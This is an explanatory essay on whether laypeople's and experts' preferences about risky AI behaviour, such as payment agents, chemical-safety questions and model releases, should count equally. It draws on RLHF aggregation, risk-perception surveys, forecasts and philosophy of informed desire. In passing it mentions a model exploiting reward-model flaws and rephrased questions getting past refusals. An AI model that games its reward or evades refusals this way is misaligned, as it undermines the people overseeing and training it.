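# Should people's preferences about risky AI behaviour count equally when they know different amounts about the risk?

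## What does it mean for preferences about risky AI behaviour to count equally?

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for someone with little supervision, such as paying their bills. When an invoice arrives, the agent can pay at once or ask its user for approval first. Paying at once saves time, but now and then the invoice is fake or the amount is wrong, and the user loses money. An obvious way to choose the agent's default behaviour is to ask the people who will use it. A few of them will know how often such losses happen, but most will be guessing. Should preferences based on guesses count as much as the preferences of people who know the risk?

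Risky AI behaviour means actions by an AI system that bring a benefit but carry some chance of harm to the user or others. Pollsters, governments and AI companies all ask laypeople, meaning people without professional or research knowledge of the risk, about such behaviour. The answers are stated preferences, or what people say they would choose or accept, which may differ from what they actually do.

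### Who bears the harm

With the payment agent, the person who answers the question is also the person who loses the money. In other cases, someone else may be harmed. Suppose someone asks a chatbot which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. Nearly everyone who asks this wants to stay safe, but a few people could use the answer to hurt somebody. If a pollster asks the public whether the chatbot should answer, most respondents stand to gain a little from a "yes", and the harm would fall on a few strangers. Or suppose a company is deciding whether to release a model that carries a small chance of catastrophe. The catastrophe would harm everyone, including people who were never asked.

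At present the public has little part in release decisions. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a developer may release a model once it judges the risk acceptable. In practice the leading companies base that judgement on thresholds for model capabilities, and methods for judging the total risk remain underdeveloped. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer zero for how it had set its risk tolerance, partly because there was no evidence that the company had asked the public what level of risk people would accept.

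Who bears the harm matters because most of us think people may gamble with their own money more freely than with a stranger's safety. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a self-driving car that learns its driving style from its passengers. Driving faster suits the passengers but exposes everyone else to more pollution. Baum cites an estimate that energy use per mile varies by 13% depending on how developers program such a car, a large amount across a whole fleet. Giving every passenger's preferences equal weight would still leave out the people outside the car.

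### How researchers and developers collect the answers

The simplest way to measure a person's general attitude to risk is to ask a survey question, such as how willing they are to take risks. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) cites a German study of about 22,000 people in which that one question gave a fairly reliable estimate.

Researchers can also offer people choices between options described in detail. One standard version is a list of ten choices between two lotteries. The safer lottery pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. In the top row, the chance of the higher prize is one in ten for both lotteries, and it rises by a tenth with each row. Someone who cares only about the average payoff switches to the riskier lottery at the fifth row, while a more cautious person switches later. Clatterbuck and her co-authors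 show how an AI travel planner could do the same with flights, by offering a choice between a long layover and a short one with a greater chance of delay. They also warn that people's answers to hypothetical choices vary with the stakes and the context, and poorly predict what people actually do.

AI developers mostly rely on a third method, which is to show someone two outputs from a model and ask which is better.

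These methods differ in how much people's ignorance of the risk can affect their answers. In the lottery list, the researcher prints the odds, so everyone works from the same figures. A survey question about whether a payment agent should act alone usually gives no odds, so each respondent relies on their own estimate. The same is true when someone compares two AI outputs.

People's comparisons of outputs change how models behave, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the outputs that people rated higher. Before RLHF starts, the model learns from a very large body of text and, usually, from example answers that people wrote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks the process into four steps.

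1. Annotators, whom the developer pays or invites to judge AI outputs, rank several outputs by some criterion, such as how harmful they are.
2. Where several annotators judged the same output, the developer combines their judgements, for example by majority rule.
3. The developer uses the results to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people would rate higher and gives each a score.
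4. The developer adjusts the original model so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often.

The third step has a standard mathematical form, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

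When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, averaging over all the comparisons in the data. The fourth step includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier version, because a model optimized too strongly for the score can exploit flaws in the reward model. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly.

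In its plain form, this formula gives equal weight to every comparison rather than to every person, so an annotator who judges 200 pairs has 200 times the influence of an annotator who judges one. The data also contain only the annotators' choices, not the beliefs behind them. Suppose two annotators both prefer the output in which the agent pays at once. One believes that fake invoices almost never arrive, while the other knows how often they arrive and is willing to accept the losses. The data are the same for both, so nobody can later tell from them which annotator was mistaken.

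### What there is to know about a risk

"Knowing about the risk" covers at least three things, and the same person rarely has them all.

People can know different things about a risk. One is how likely the harm is. A fraud analyst at a bank may know fairly precisely how many invoices are fake. Another is what the harm is like to experience. The analyst may never have had an account emptied, but someone who has will know about the weeks of phone calls, the unpaid rent and the embarrassment. A third is how the AI system works, including when the agent stops to ask, what sort of fake invoice it misses and whether the user can reverse a payment. An engineer who built the agent may know this well but have only a vague idea of how common fraud is.

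This makes it hard to rank people from less to more informed. When the bank analyst and the fraud victim disagree about the payment agent, each knows something important that the other doesn't. On the chemicals question, knowledge is similarly divided among toxicologists, people who have survived a poisoning, and the developers who know how easily a rephrased question gets past a refusal. The gaps are even wider in the release case, because there is no long record of past catastrophes to calculate the odds from and nobody has lived through the outcome.

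People can also disagree when they know the same things. Clatterbuck and her co-authors describe two diners who both value a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a dull one and think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable one. One diner tries for the fashionable restaurant, and the other books the dull one. They differ only in how much weight they give to the bad outcome. So an unusual answer about AI risk is, on its own, weak evidence that the person who gave it is misinformed.

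### What an answer can be

How much a knowledge gap should matter depends on what we take the answer to be in the first place.

A stated preference may be evidence about what is good for the person who states it. Economists commonly measure people's welfare by whether they get what they prefer. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, object that welfare can't be the same thing as getting what one prefers, because false beliefs may lead people to prefer what is worse for them. They still claim that preferences are good though fallible evidence of welfare. Sarch (2015) doubts that this is enough, since someone still has to show that the evidence is reliable. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, raise the same worry about AI training, where adding up people's reported preferences may not show how well they fare.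 On this reading, ignorance directly weakens the evidence. If a user prefers an agent that pays at once because she wrongly thinks her bank refunds every mistaken payment, her preference is weak evidence that she would be better off with that agent.

An answer may also be evidence about a fact, such as whether an output is true or whether it would help a poisoner. Coyne argues that when annotators provide this kind of evidence, developers should favour those with relevant expertise and may leave out those without it. He makes an exception for facts about what the community thinks. A representative group of laypeople can provide evidence about these without special expertise, as in a poll.

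An answer may instead be a use of the speaker's right to a say, which Coyne calls authority. Annotators with authority give developers a reason to act because of who they are, whether or not they have the facts right. He thinks they can have this authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer consents. Baum traces the idea to procedural justice, the principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. He cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2004 that the programmers of a powerful AI have no prior claim to a larger vote on its design than anyone else. If an answer is a vote, it is much less clear that it should count for less when the speaker knows less, since democracies do not allocate votes by tests of knowledge.

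(Coyne also describes annotators who merely apply the developer's own standards to new cases. Nobody is asking for their preferences, so the question of equal authority hardly arises.)

Someone who says "release the model" can be guessing at the chance of catastrophe, saying what she would accept for herself, and casting something like a vote, all at once. Baum points out a tension between two popular reasons for asking the public. We can check the claim that crowds are wise only against an independent standard of a good result, but those who ask the public because people have a right to a say are trying to avoid imposing such a standard.

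### Three meanings of equality

"Counting equally" is also ambiguous. Baum distinguishes three decisions that anyone combining people's views has to make, and each has its own form of equality. The decisions are whose views to include, how to find out what those views are, and how to combine them.

Equal inclusion means that everyone with a claim to be asked has the same chance of being asked, which is hard to achieve. Baum notes that about a quarter of humanity is under 15. Elections routinely exclude children on the ground that they can't yet make reasoned judgements, and few people object to excluding them for this lack of understanding.

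Preferences count equally when each person's answer has the same influence on the combined result. This doesn't require taking answers at face value, which means using them as people gave them, mistakes included. A researcher could adjust everyone's answer for known errors and then count each adjusted answer once.

In social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, equal weight corresponds exactly to a condition called anonymity. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) include it among their conditions in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, which asks which options a society should consent to, with the limits on AI systems among its examples. A rule is anonymous if the result stays the same whenever people swap ballots. If the ballots contain only preferences, a rule that gives experts extra weight is not anonymous, because the result could change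 if an expert and a layperson swapped theirs.

Anonymity does not require majority rule. Dong and colleagues also propose a rule that lets a minority block an option if all its members disapprove of it and rank it low enough, with the required rank depending on the size of the group. With 100 people and 20 options, a group of 25 can block an option if they all disapprove of it and there are at least 16 others that they all prefer. Every ballot counts equally, but a quarter of the population can still protect itself from something the rest would enjoy at its expense. This matters for cases like the chemicals question, where people might otherwise want to give potential victims extra votes.

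The word "weighting" causes confusion here, because pollsters weight answers to make people count equally. If older people make up half the population but only a quarter of the sample, a pollster counts their answers for more until they make up half of the result. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the population's answer as a sum in which each group's answer is multiplied by that group's share of the population, which is what equal weight per person requires. They also show that this total can hide large differences between groups. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose an option, the total is 50%, and a model that swapped the two groups' figures would still match it. If one group knew the risk and the other didn't, the total alone would not show that knowledge made any difference.

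Giving everyone's preferences equal weight is a moral commitment, not a neutral default. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's views never avoids such commitments and often just makes them harder to see. Equal weight may well be right, but it needs reasons as much as the alternatives do.

### Weighting, correction and informing

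The user from the earlier example wants her agent to pay at once because she believes, wrongly, that her bank refunds every mistake. One could do three things about her answer besides leaving it as it is.

*Weighting* leaves her stated preference unchanged but gives it less influence than the preferences of people who know the bank's rules. Whoever does this has to choose which of the three kinds of knowledge to measure, and find a way to measure it. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, accept that different groups' preferences may deserve different weights at different stages of building an AI system, though they do not single out knowledge as the reason. They want the public to decide the weights too, perhaps through a council advised by experts, so that experts can't simply override everyone else with technical arguments.

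Under *correction*, the researcher estimates what she would have preferred if she had known that the bank doesn't refund such losses, and counts that estimate at full weight in place of her actual answer. The most ambitious version is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", in which a superintelligent AI would work out what people would want if they were as intelligent as it is. A modest version might change only her belief about the bank. In both versions, someone else decides what she would prefer, and she may not recognise the result as hers.

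*Informing* means telling her about the bank's rules before she answers. Bachmann and colleagues lean towards this approach when they say broad public control of AI will typically call for deliberation, since most of the people a system affects are not experts in machine learning. If she still wants the agent to pay at once, her answer counts like anyone else's, and nobody has had to guess it. But informing thousands of people takes time and money, some won't read the briefing, and whoever writes it decides which facts to include.

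## How far do people differ in what they know and want about AI risk?

Weighting people's preferences, correcting them or informing people matters most when those who know less about a risk want something different from those who know more. Several surveys have found differences between the public and AI experts, but it is harder to say how much of the difference comes from knowledge.

### The same scenarios, rated by the public and by experts

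*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared how members of the public and academic AI experts rated the same 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "creates many jobs" or "decides on medical treatments". A survey company chose the public sample of 1,100 people in Germany to match the population in age, gender, social position and region. The researchers recruited the 119 experts, most of them also in Germany, through their own professional networks and public lists of email addresses. Each person rated a random 15 of the statements on how likely the development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall.

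On a scale from −100 to +100, the public's average risk rating was 34.7 and the experts' was 19.3. The public found the developments slightly useless (−5.2), while the experts found them somewhat useful (15.3). Both groups' overall ratings were negative on average, at −19.7 for the public and −4.0 for the experts. Brauner and colleagues call these differences small because ratings varied far more within each group than between the two.

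The averages also hide some developments that worried the experts more than the public.

| Development | Experts' risk rating | Public's risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| AI drives cars by itself | −11.1 | 36.1 |
| AI decides on medical treatments | 12.8 | 45.9 |
| AI destroys many jobs | 46.4 | 48.7 |
| AI supervises our behaviour in public | 61.5 | 45.8 |
| AI prefers certain groups of people | 62.3 | 38.2 |
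| Criminals misuse AI | 77.8 | 68.4 |

The experts worried less about handing tasks such as driving to machines, and more about surveillance, bias and crime. Giving their ratings extra weight would therefore lower the combined level of concern about self-driving cars and raise it for surveillance.

Brauner and colleagues also estimated how heavily each group weighs risk against benefit. For each group they fitted an equation that predicts a person's overall rating from that person's average risk and benefit ratings. On the same −100 to +100 scale, the equations are:

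Public: overall = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Experts: overall = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

Risk counts about half as much as benefit in the public's overall rating of AI, and about a third as much in the experts'. If the public kept its own equation for combining risk and benefit but saw as much of each as the experts do (19.3 and 15.3), its overall rating would rise from −19.7 to about zero, slightly above the experts' −4.0. On this rough calculation, the groups' ratings differ because they see different amounts of risk and benefit, and the different weights explain almost none of the gap.

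Correcting people's factual beliefs may not remove the gap in ratings of risk and benefit, because how useful something is depends on what a person wants. For example, the experts thought it more likely than the public did that AI will destroy many jobs, and the two groups rated the risk nearly the same. Yet the experts' overall view of this outcome was roughly neutral (2.9), while the public's was clearly negative (−33.5), so telling the public what the experts expect would be unlikely to reassure them.

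The two groups also differed in their circumstances. The experts' median age was 36.5, against 51 for the public, and 78% were men, against 48%. The question was about personal risk, so an AI researcher with good job prospects and an office worker without them could give different answers and both be right.

### How much safer than a plane?

The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) asked 933 Australians how safe AI should be, and 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, according to *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026). Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, says expert forecasters put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher than the risk from commercial aviation, and AI experts put it 30,000 times higher.

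His article doesn't show the calculation, but we can reproduce both figures fairly closely from a 2022 forecasting tournament. Hadshar summarises the results in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament. Of the 169 participants, 89 were experts, about 30 of whom specialised in AI, and 80 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions.

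The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity, and a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction.

1. A 0.38% chance of losing all 8 billion people amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, meaning the number of deaths multiplied by their probability.
2. The remaining 1.75% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people, adds 14 million.
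3. Spread over 75 years, the total of 44 million comes to about 590,000 expected deaths a year.
4. Noetel puts deaths in commercial aviation at about 150 a year, and 590,000 is roughly 4,000 times as many.

The AI experts' medians were 12% for a catastrophe and 3% for extinction, and the same steps give a ratio of about 28,000. The result is also consistent with Noetel's comparison to five Dreamliners crashing every day, since 590,000 deaths a year is about 320 per plane.

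Aviation deaths vary from year to year. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 394 deaths on board in 2025 and an average of 198 a year over five years. Using that average would lower the ratio to about 3,000, which hardly changes the conclusion.

A bigger problem is that the two numbers measure different things. The aviation figure is the number of people who die each year. The AI figure is an average over possible futures. The superforecasters estimate that no such catastrophe happens in about 98% of those futures, and in the rest, hundreds of millions or billions of people die. Someone could reasonably regard a small chance of extinction as much worse than the same number of expected deaths in plane crashes, or distrust forecasts that reach to 2100. Hadshar notes that nobody has tested superforecasters over such long periods.

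It's also unclear how much people would give up for this level of safety, since a respondent can ask for AI to be as safe as flying without sacrificing anything. In *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, one of the researchers behind SARA's 2024 wave admitted not knowing whether the answers would have changed if the survey had made the trade-offs clearer.

Some questions in the 2025 survey involved a trade-off. Noetel reports that 80% of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would refuse even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. These answers give me no reason to suspect that respondents were ignorant of the odds, because the questions included them.

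A respondent with no idea how dangerous AI is could answer these questions as well as an expert could, though many people may find it hard to picture the difference between 5% and 0.5%.

People can also want AI to be very safe without believing it could kill everyone. In October 2025, the polling company Roy Morgan asked 1,413 Australians whether AI presents a risk of human extinction within two decades, and 75% said no.

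Experts set aviation's limit of one in a billion by consensus, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a way to certify AI systems. The paper calls for public deliberation on similar limits for AI. It notes that some uses, such as emergency response, have no accident record from which to derive a limit.

### Experts disagree with one another

In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters', even after the participants had exchanged arguments for months. It is hard to say which group knew more, since the AI experts knew the technology better but the superforecasters had a better forecasting record. Participants also had to predict one another's forecasts, and those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of the risk. Hadshar warns that superforecasters may have done well at this only because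 they are a small group who often talk to each other.

AI researchers as a whole are divided too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures. Before the discussion at the Harvard event that the paper studied, the audience's average answer to a similar question was 50.5%. These people had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk, so their answers are weak evidence of what the public thinks.

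*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes another worried group, most of whom had some experience in AI. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Epoch AI says that such views are fairly common among people who work on AI safety. The surveys don't show whether those people became worried by learning something that other AI researchers don't know, or entered the field because they were already worried.

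A Delphi study tries to remove disagreements that arise only because people understand a question differently. Experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues took 272 experts through three such rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The panel included risk managers from large companies, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and university researchers, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. For each of 24 risks, the experts estimated the probability of different levels of harm over the next five years.

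The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies take no additional measures. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design. Five risks stayed above 10% even if practical safeguards were in place.

The panel was judging a different question from the tournament's, so its far more alarming numbers are not directly comparable. Catastrophic harm here began at about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a very expensive cyberattack would count. The figures are also averages. The range of 16.9% to 26.4% around the 21.5% shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average belief, and individual experts may be far outside it. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

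To work out what a layperson would want if her beliefs were accurate, someone has to decide which beliefs are accurate. That is hard for the chance of extinction, because the estimates of two groups in the same tournament differ eightfold.

### Does less knowledge go with more tolerance of risk?

In Brauner and colleagues' survey, the public saw more risk than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) found the reverse. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public's figure was 35%. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts on this panel include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies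 and policy specialists.

The two results are compatible. Brauner and colleagues asked respondents how risky various developments would be for them personally, while the institute asked how likely one kind of disaster was. Someone can think a large disaster unlikely and still feel that AI threatens her job or privacy.

Neither question measures how much risk people would tolerate. Suppose two people would both accept up to a 50% chance of such an event in return for the benefits of AI. One believes the chance is 35% and approves of AI development, and the other believes it is 62% and objects. A poll that recorded only their approval would make the first person look more tolerant of risk, although both have the same limit. If the higher estimate is right and the first person came to believe it, she would object too.

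Brauner and colleagues review several studies of how people's own knowledge relates to their attitudes, and the results are mixed. Lee and colleagues (2024) found that people who knew more about ChatGPT, had more education or were more interested in politics tended to see greater risks in AI. But Novozhilova and colleagues (2024) found that people who were more technically competent and more familiar with AI trusted it more. Knowledge can also raise trust in self-driving cars and so lower the perceived risk. Perhaps using a technology makes people comfortable with it, while reading about its failures makes them wary. It's also possible that people who already trust AI spend more time learning to use it.

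People's preferences about AI regulation vary with how risky they think AI is. In an experiment in seven countries, citizens chose between approaches to regulating AI and generally put safety before innovation. This preference was strongest among those who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and important for their own lives. But a person can see AI as risky because she knows a lot about it or because she has misunderstood it, so this result doesn't show whether knowledge makes people more cautious.

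### Is the gap a measure of ignorance?

Laypeople can rate a risk differently from experts without having the facts wrong, as the psychologist Paul Slovic showed in *Perception of Risk* (1987). He described a study in which several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it 20th.

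The experts' judgements of risk closely followed the number of deaths per year. Laypeople's estimates of annual deaths were somewhat like the technical estimates, but their judgements of risk depended more on whether a hazard filled people with dread, whether those exposed to it could control it, and whether it could kill a great many people at once. They also cared about fairness, such as whether the people in danger were the ones who benefited.

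Part of the gap exists because the two groups mean different things by "risk". Someone might call the release of a powerful AI model very risky because it could harm people who never agreed to it. If an expert convinced her that harm was less likely than she thought, she might still object just as strongly. It would be a mistake to treat her answer as a bad estimate of the number of deaths.

But not every difference is one of values. Attitudes to self-driving cars, for example, can reflect both error and values. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reviews research which found that people want these cars to be much safer than human drivers before they accept them. One reason is that most people think they drive better than average, so being told that a car is safer than the average driver doesn't impress them. Many of them must be wrong,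 since only half of all drivers can be better than the median. Another reason is that people would rather have a human than an algorithm responsible for a crash, even when the outcome is the same. More information about driving skill might change the first attitude but not necessarily the second. If researchers only ask people how safe the cars should be, they can't distinguish between the two.

The same problem arises with people's views on AI regulation. The EU's AI Act bans some AI systems, imposes strict requirements on those it classes as high-risk, and leaves those with minimal risk to voluntary standards. In *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2026) asked 1,421 laypeople in Germany, Spain, France and the United States about 48 AI systems from all three categories. Participants saw moderate risk in all 48 and wanted them all regulated, but mostly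 opposed bans.

Lima and colleagues offer two interpretations. Laypeople may be unable to tell more dangerous systems from less dangerous ones, and so need better information about AI, or they may want minimum standards for every system. The second interpretation has some independent support. In the European Commission's public consultation before the Act, 55% of businesses agreed that only high-risk systems should face mandatory requirements, compared with 39% of citizens. Businesses may know more about AI, but they also have to pay for compliance. The law's risk categories are also partly political judgements, so disagreeing with them doesn't prove ignorance.

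The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues found in *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks* (2012) that the people who knew the most science were the most divided about the risk of climate change. This suggests that ignorance didn't cause most of the disagreement. They tested 1,540 American adults on basic science and arithmetic, asked how serious a risk climate change was, and measured whether each person leaned towards equality and community or towards hierarchy and individualism. Higher scorers were slightly more worried than lower scorers among egalitarians, but less worried among hierarchical individualists.

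Kahan's explanation is that people have good reason to hold their group's views, and that better reasoners are better at defending those views. His test covered general scientific knowledge rather than knowledge of the climate, and Americans were already divided over climate change along political lines. Opinions about AI may not follow political lines as closely. Where they do, teaching people more science could leave them further apart. Surveys taken before and after people receive information are a better guide to what informing them would do.

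## Why would an informed preference carry more authority?

Some people would change their minds about an AI risk if they learned more about it. Many philosophers and economists have argued that what a person would want after learning the facts is a better guide to what is good for her than what she wants now. If they are right, a poll of people who are mostly guessing may record the wrong preferences, but it doesn't follow that those people should count for less.

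### Wanting gin and reaching for petrol

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle that he believes contains gin but that actually contains petrol. In a sense he wants to drink what is in the bottle, since he is about to do so, but pouring it for him would not be a favour. He wants it only because he thinks it will make a gin and tonic.

The economist John Harsanyi gives a medical example in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. Ron has a bad case of pneumonia, for which drug A is the best treatment. He asks for drug B because he wrongly thinks it is better, although it would do almost nothing for him. If he knew the medical facts, he would ask for A.

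Much the same applies to the user who wants her payment agent to pay immediately because she believes her bank refunds every mistake. She wants to save time without losing money, but under the bank's actual rules, paying immediately may not let her do that.

In these examples, learning the facts doesn't change people's goals, but people can also be wrong about the goal itself. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Sobel grants that her desire is real but argues that it is for the marriage she falsely imagines, not the one she would get.

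### What would the person have to know?

Philosophers disagree about how much a person has to know, and what else about her may have to change, before her preference should carry this extra authority.

The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that what is desirable for someone is what he would desire if he had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. By this very demanding standard, the user needs an accurate sense of how likely losing the money is and what it would be like.

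Richard Brandt proposed in a 1979 book that a person's rational desires are the ones that survive when she repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. He called this process "cognitive psychotherapy", which a person can do without a therapist. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) recounts Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles, who should ask himself whether he would prefer the new job after going through this process.

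One difficulty is that some desires don't change when people learn the facts. Brandt counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure to the facts would weaken it. A terror of automatic payments would therefore pass his test if no amount of reassuring statistics reduced it. The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that the test separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, rather than rational desires from irrational ones.

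Peter Railton's version addresses another problem, that learning a great deal can turn someone into a different sort of person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of a labourer with little education. If he had learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems, he might want to spend his evenings on a hard problem, but we can infer little from that about how he should spend them now. Railton therefore asks what a fully informed version of a person, acting as an adviser, would want his actual self to want in his actual situation. An adviser who knew everything about invoice fraud might enjoy checking invoices, but still recommend automatic payment to a user who finds checking tedious and would do it badly.

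Harsanyi drew the distinction economists use most, between manifest and true preferences, in a chapter of Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). A person's *manifest* preferences are those her behaviour shows, including any that come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her *true* preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi thought that society should try to satisfy true preferences. He also held that the final test of what is good for someone must be her own preferences, a principle he called preference autonomy. On this view, when we say that she wants something bad for her, we must mean that it conflicts with what she wants at a deeper level.

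### Evidence of welfare, or what welfare consists in?

Hausman and McPherson treat preferences as fallible evidence of welfare, so they can explain why information matters without these idealised selves. A person's preference is good evidence of what would benefit her when she is trying to benefit herself and is a competent judge of how to do it. False beliefs about the options make her a worse judge.

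The philosopher David Enoch argued in 2005 that requiring preferences to be informed is harder to justify for those who think that wanting something is what *makes* it good for a person. In Sobel's account of the argument, Enoch uses the example of a watch. It makes sense to check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if a person's desires determine what is good for her, it is hard to see why anyone should correct her beliefs first.

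Sobel replies with an example. Suppose researchers want to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. They might have her cleanse her palate between samples and vary the order, so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't affect her verdict on the first one. These steps only ensure that she responds to the ice cream as it really tastes, so the researchers can take them without any view about which flavour she ought to like. In the same way, information ensures that someone's preference responds to what the option is really like.

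This seems a good answer to Enoch. The disagreement matters little for questions about AI, because on both views a preference loses authority when it depends on false beliefs about the option.

### The same facts, presented differently

Velleman objects to Brandt that the same facts can be presented in many ways, and what a person wants may depend on the presentation. A column of figures and a film can both be accurate, but they may lead people to opposite preferences. Asking for the most vivid presentation doesn't solve this problem, because several could be equally vivid.

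Experiments support the psychological part of this objection. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people view a medical treatment more favourably when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die, even though the probabilities are identical. Similarly, a pollster asking about the payment agent might well get different answers by saying that one payment in 2,000 goes to a fraudster than by saying that 99.95% of payments reach the right person, although both statements describe the same fact.

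Sidgwick's standard is a partial answer, because it requires a forecast to be accurate as well as vivid. A film that makes fraud feel far more common than it is would not meet it. But the standard doesn't help us choose between two accurate presentations.

Another reply is to accept that there is sometimes no single answer. In *Against utilitarianism*, an online discussion of Sobel's work, one participant compares the problem to baldness. A good definition of "bald" need not classify every head. Likewise, if some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life to her and others a different one, perhaps neither life is better for her.

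A researcher could apply this idea by presenting the facts in several accurate ways and treating a preference as informed only if it stays the same across them. If a user wants instant payment after reading one version but not after reading another, the researcher has no informed preference to substitute for the user's own answer.

### Could one mind hold all the relevant experiences?

*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) argues that such accounts are unworkable if the adviser must know what every possible life is like. Sobel's best-known example is the first kiss. To compare all the first kisses someone could have had, the adviser would need to experience each one, but after a few, no further kiss could feel like a first. If she instead forgot each life before trying the next, she might reach different verdicts at different times, and we would need some way to decide which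 to trust.

In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) makes a similar argument about character. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, illustrates it with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Each life takes a particular sort of person to appreciate it fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no settled personality from which to prefer one to the other.

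Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could speak for the original person. Someone who lacks empathy may not care what a more empathetic version of herself would want. Norlin compares her to a person who hates chocolate and sees no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to.

Norlin replies that these arguments apply only when "full information" means everything there is to know, and that they lose much of their force if it means everything the person is capable of knowing. Other versions require even less, such as Williams's, which requires only that people have no false beliefs. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers Rosati by arguing that a person's ideals about who to become already help motivate her, so a theory that starts from her motivations can take those ideals into account. Sobel himself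 wrote in 2009 that informed-desire theories were still the most plausible account of well-being available, although he hadn't answered every objection to them.

The more modest versions are enough for the payment agent, because a user who learns her bank's refund rules is still the same person, with the same bills and the same dislike of paperwork. Whether to release a powerful AI model is a harder question. To have Sidgwick's perfect forecast, someone would need to know what it is like to live through a catastrophe and what it is like to live in a world the model had greatly improved. Telling people the best estimate of the odds would correct only part of their ignorance.

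### Is there a rational agent inside?

Experiments have found many cases where people lack the stable, context-independent preferences that economists have traditionally assumed. A common response is to treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that this approach assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that nobody has good grounds for believing in such an agent.

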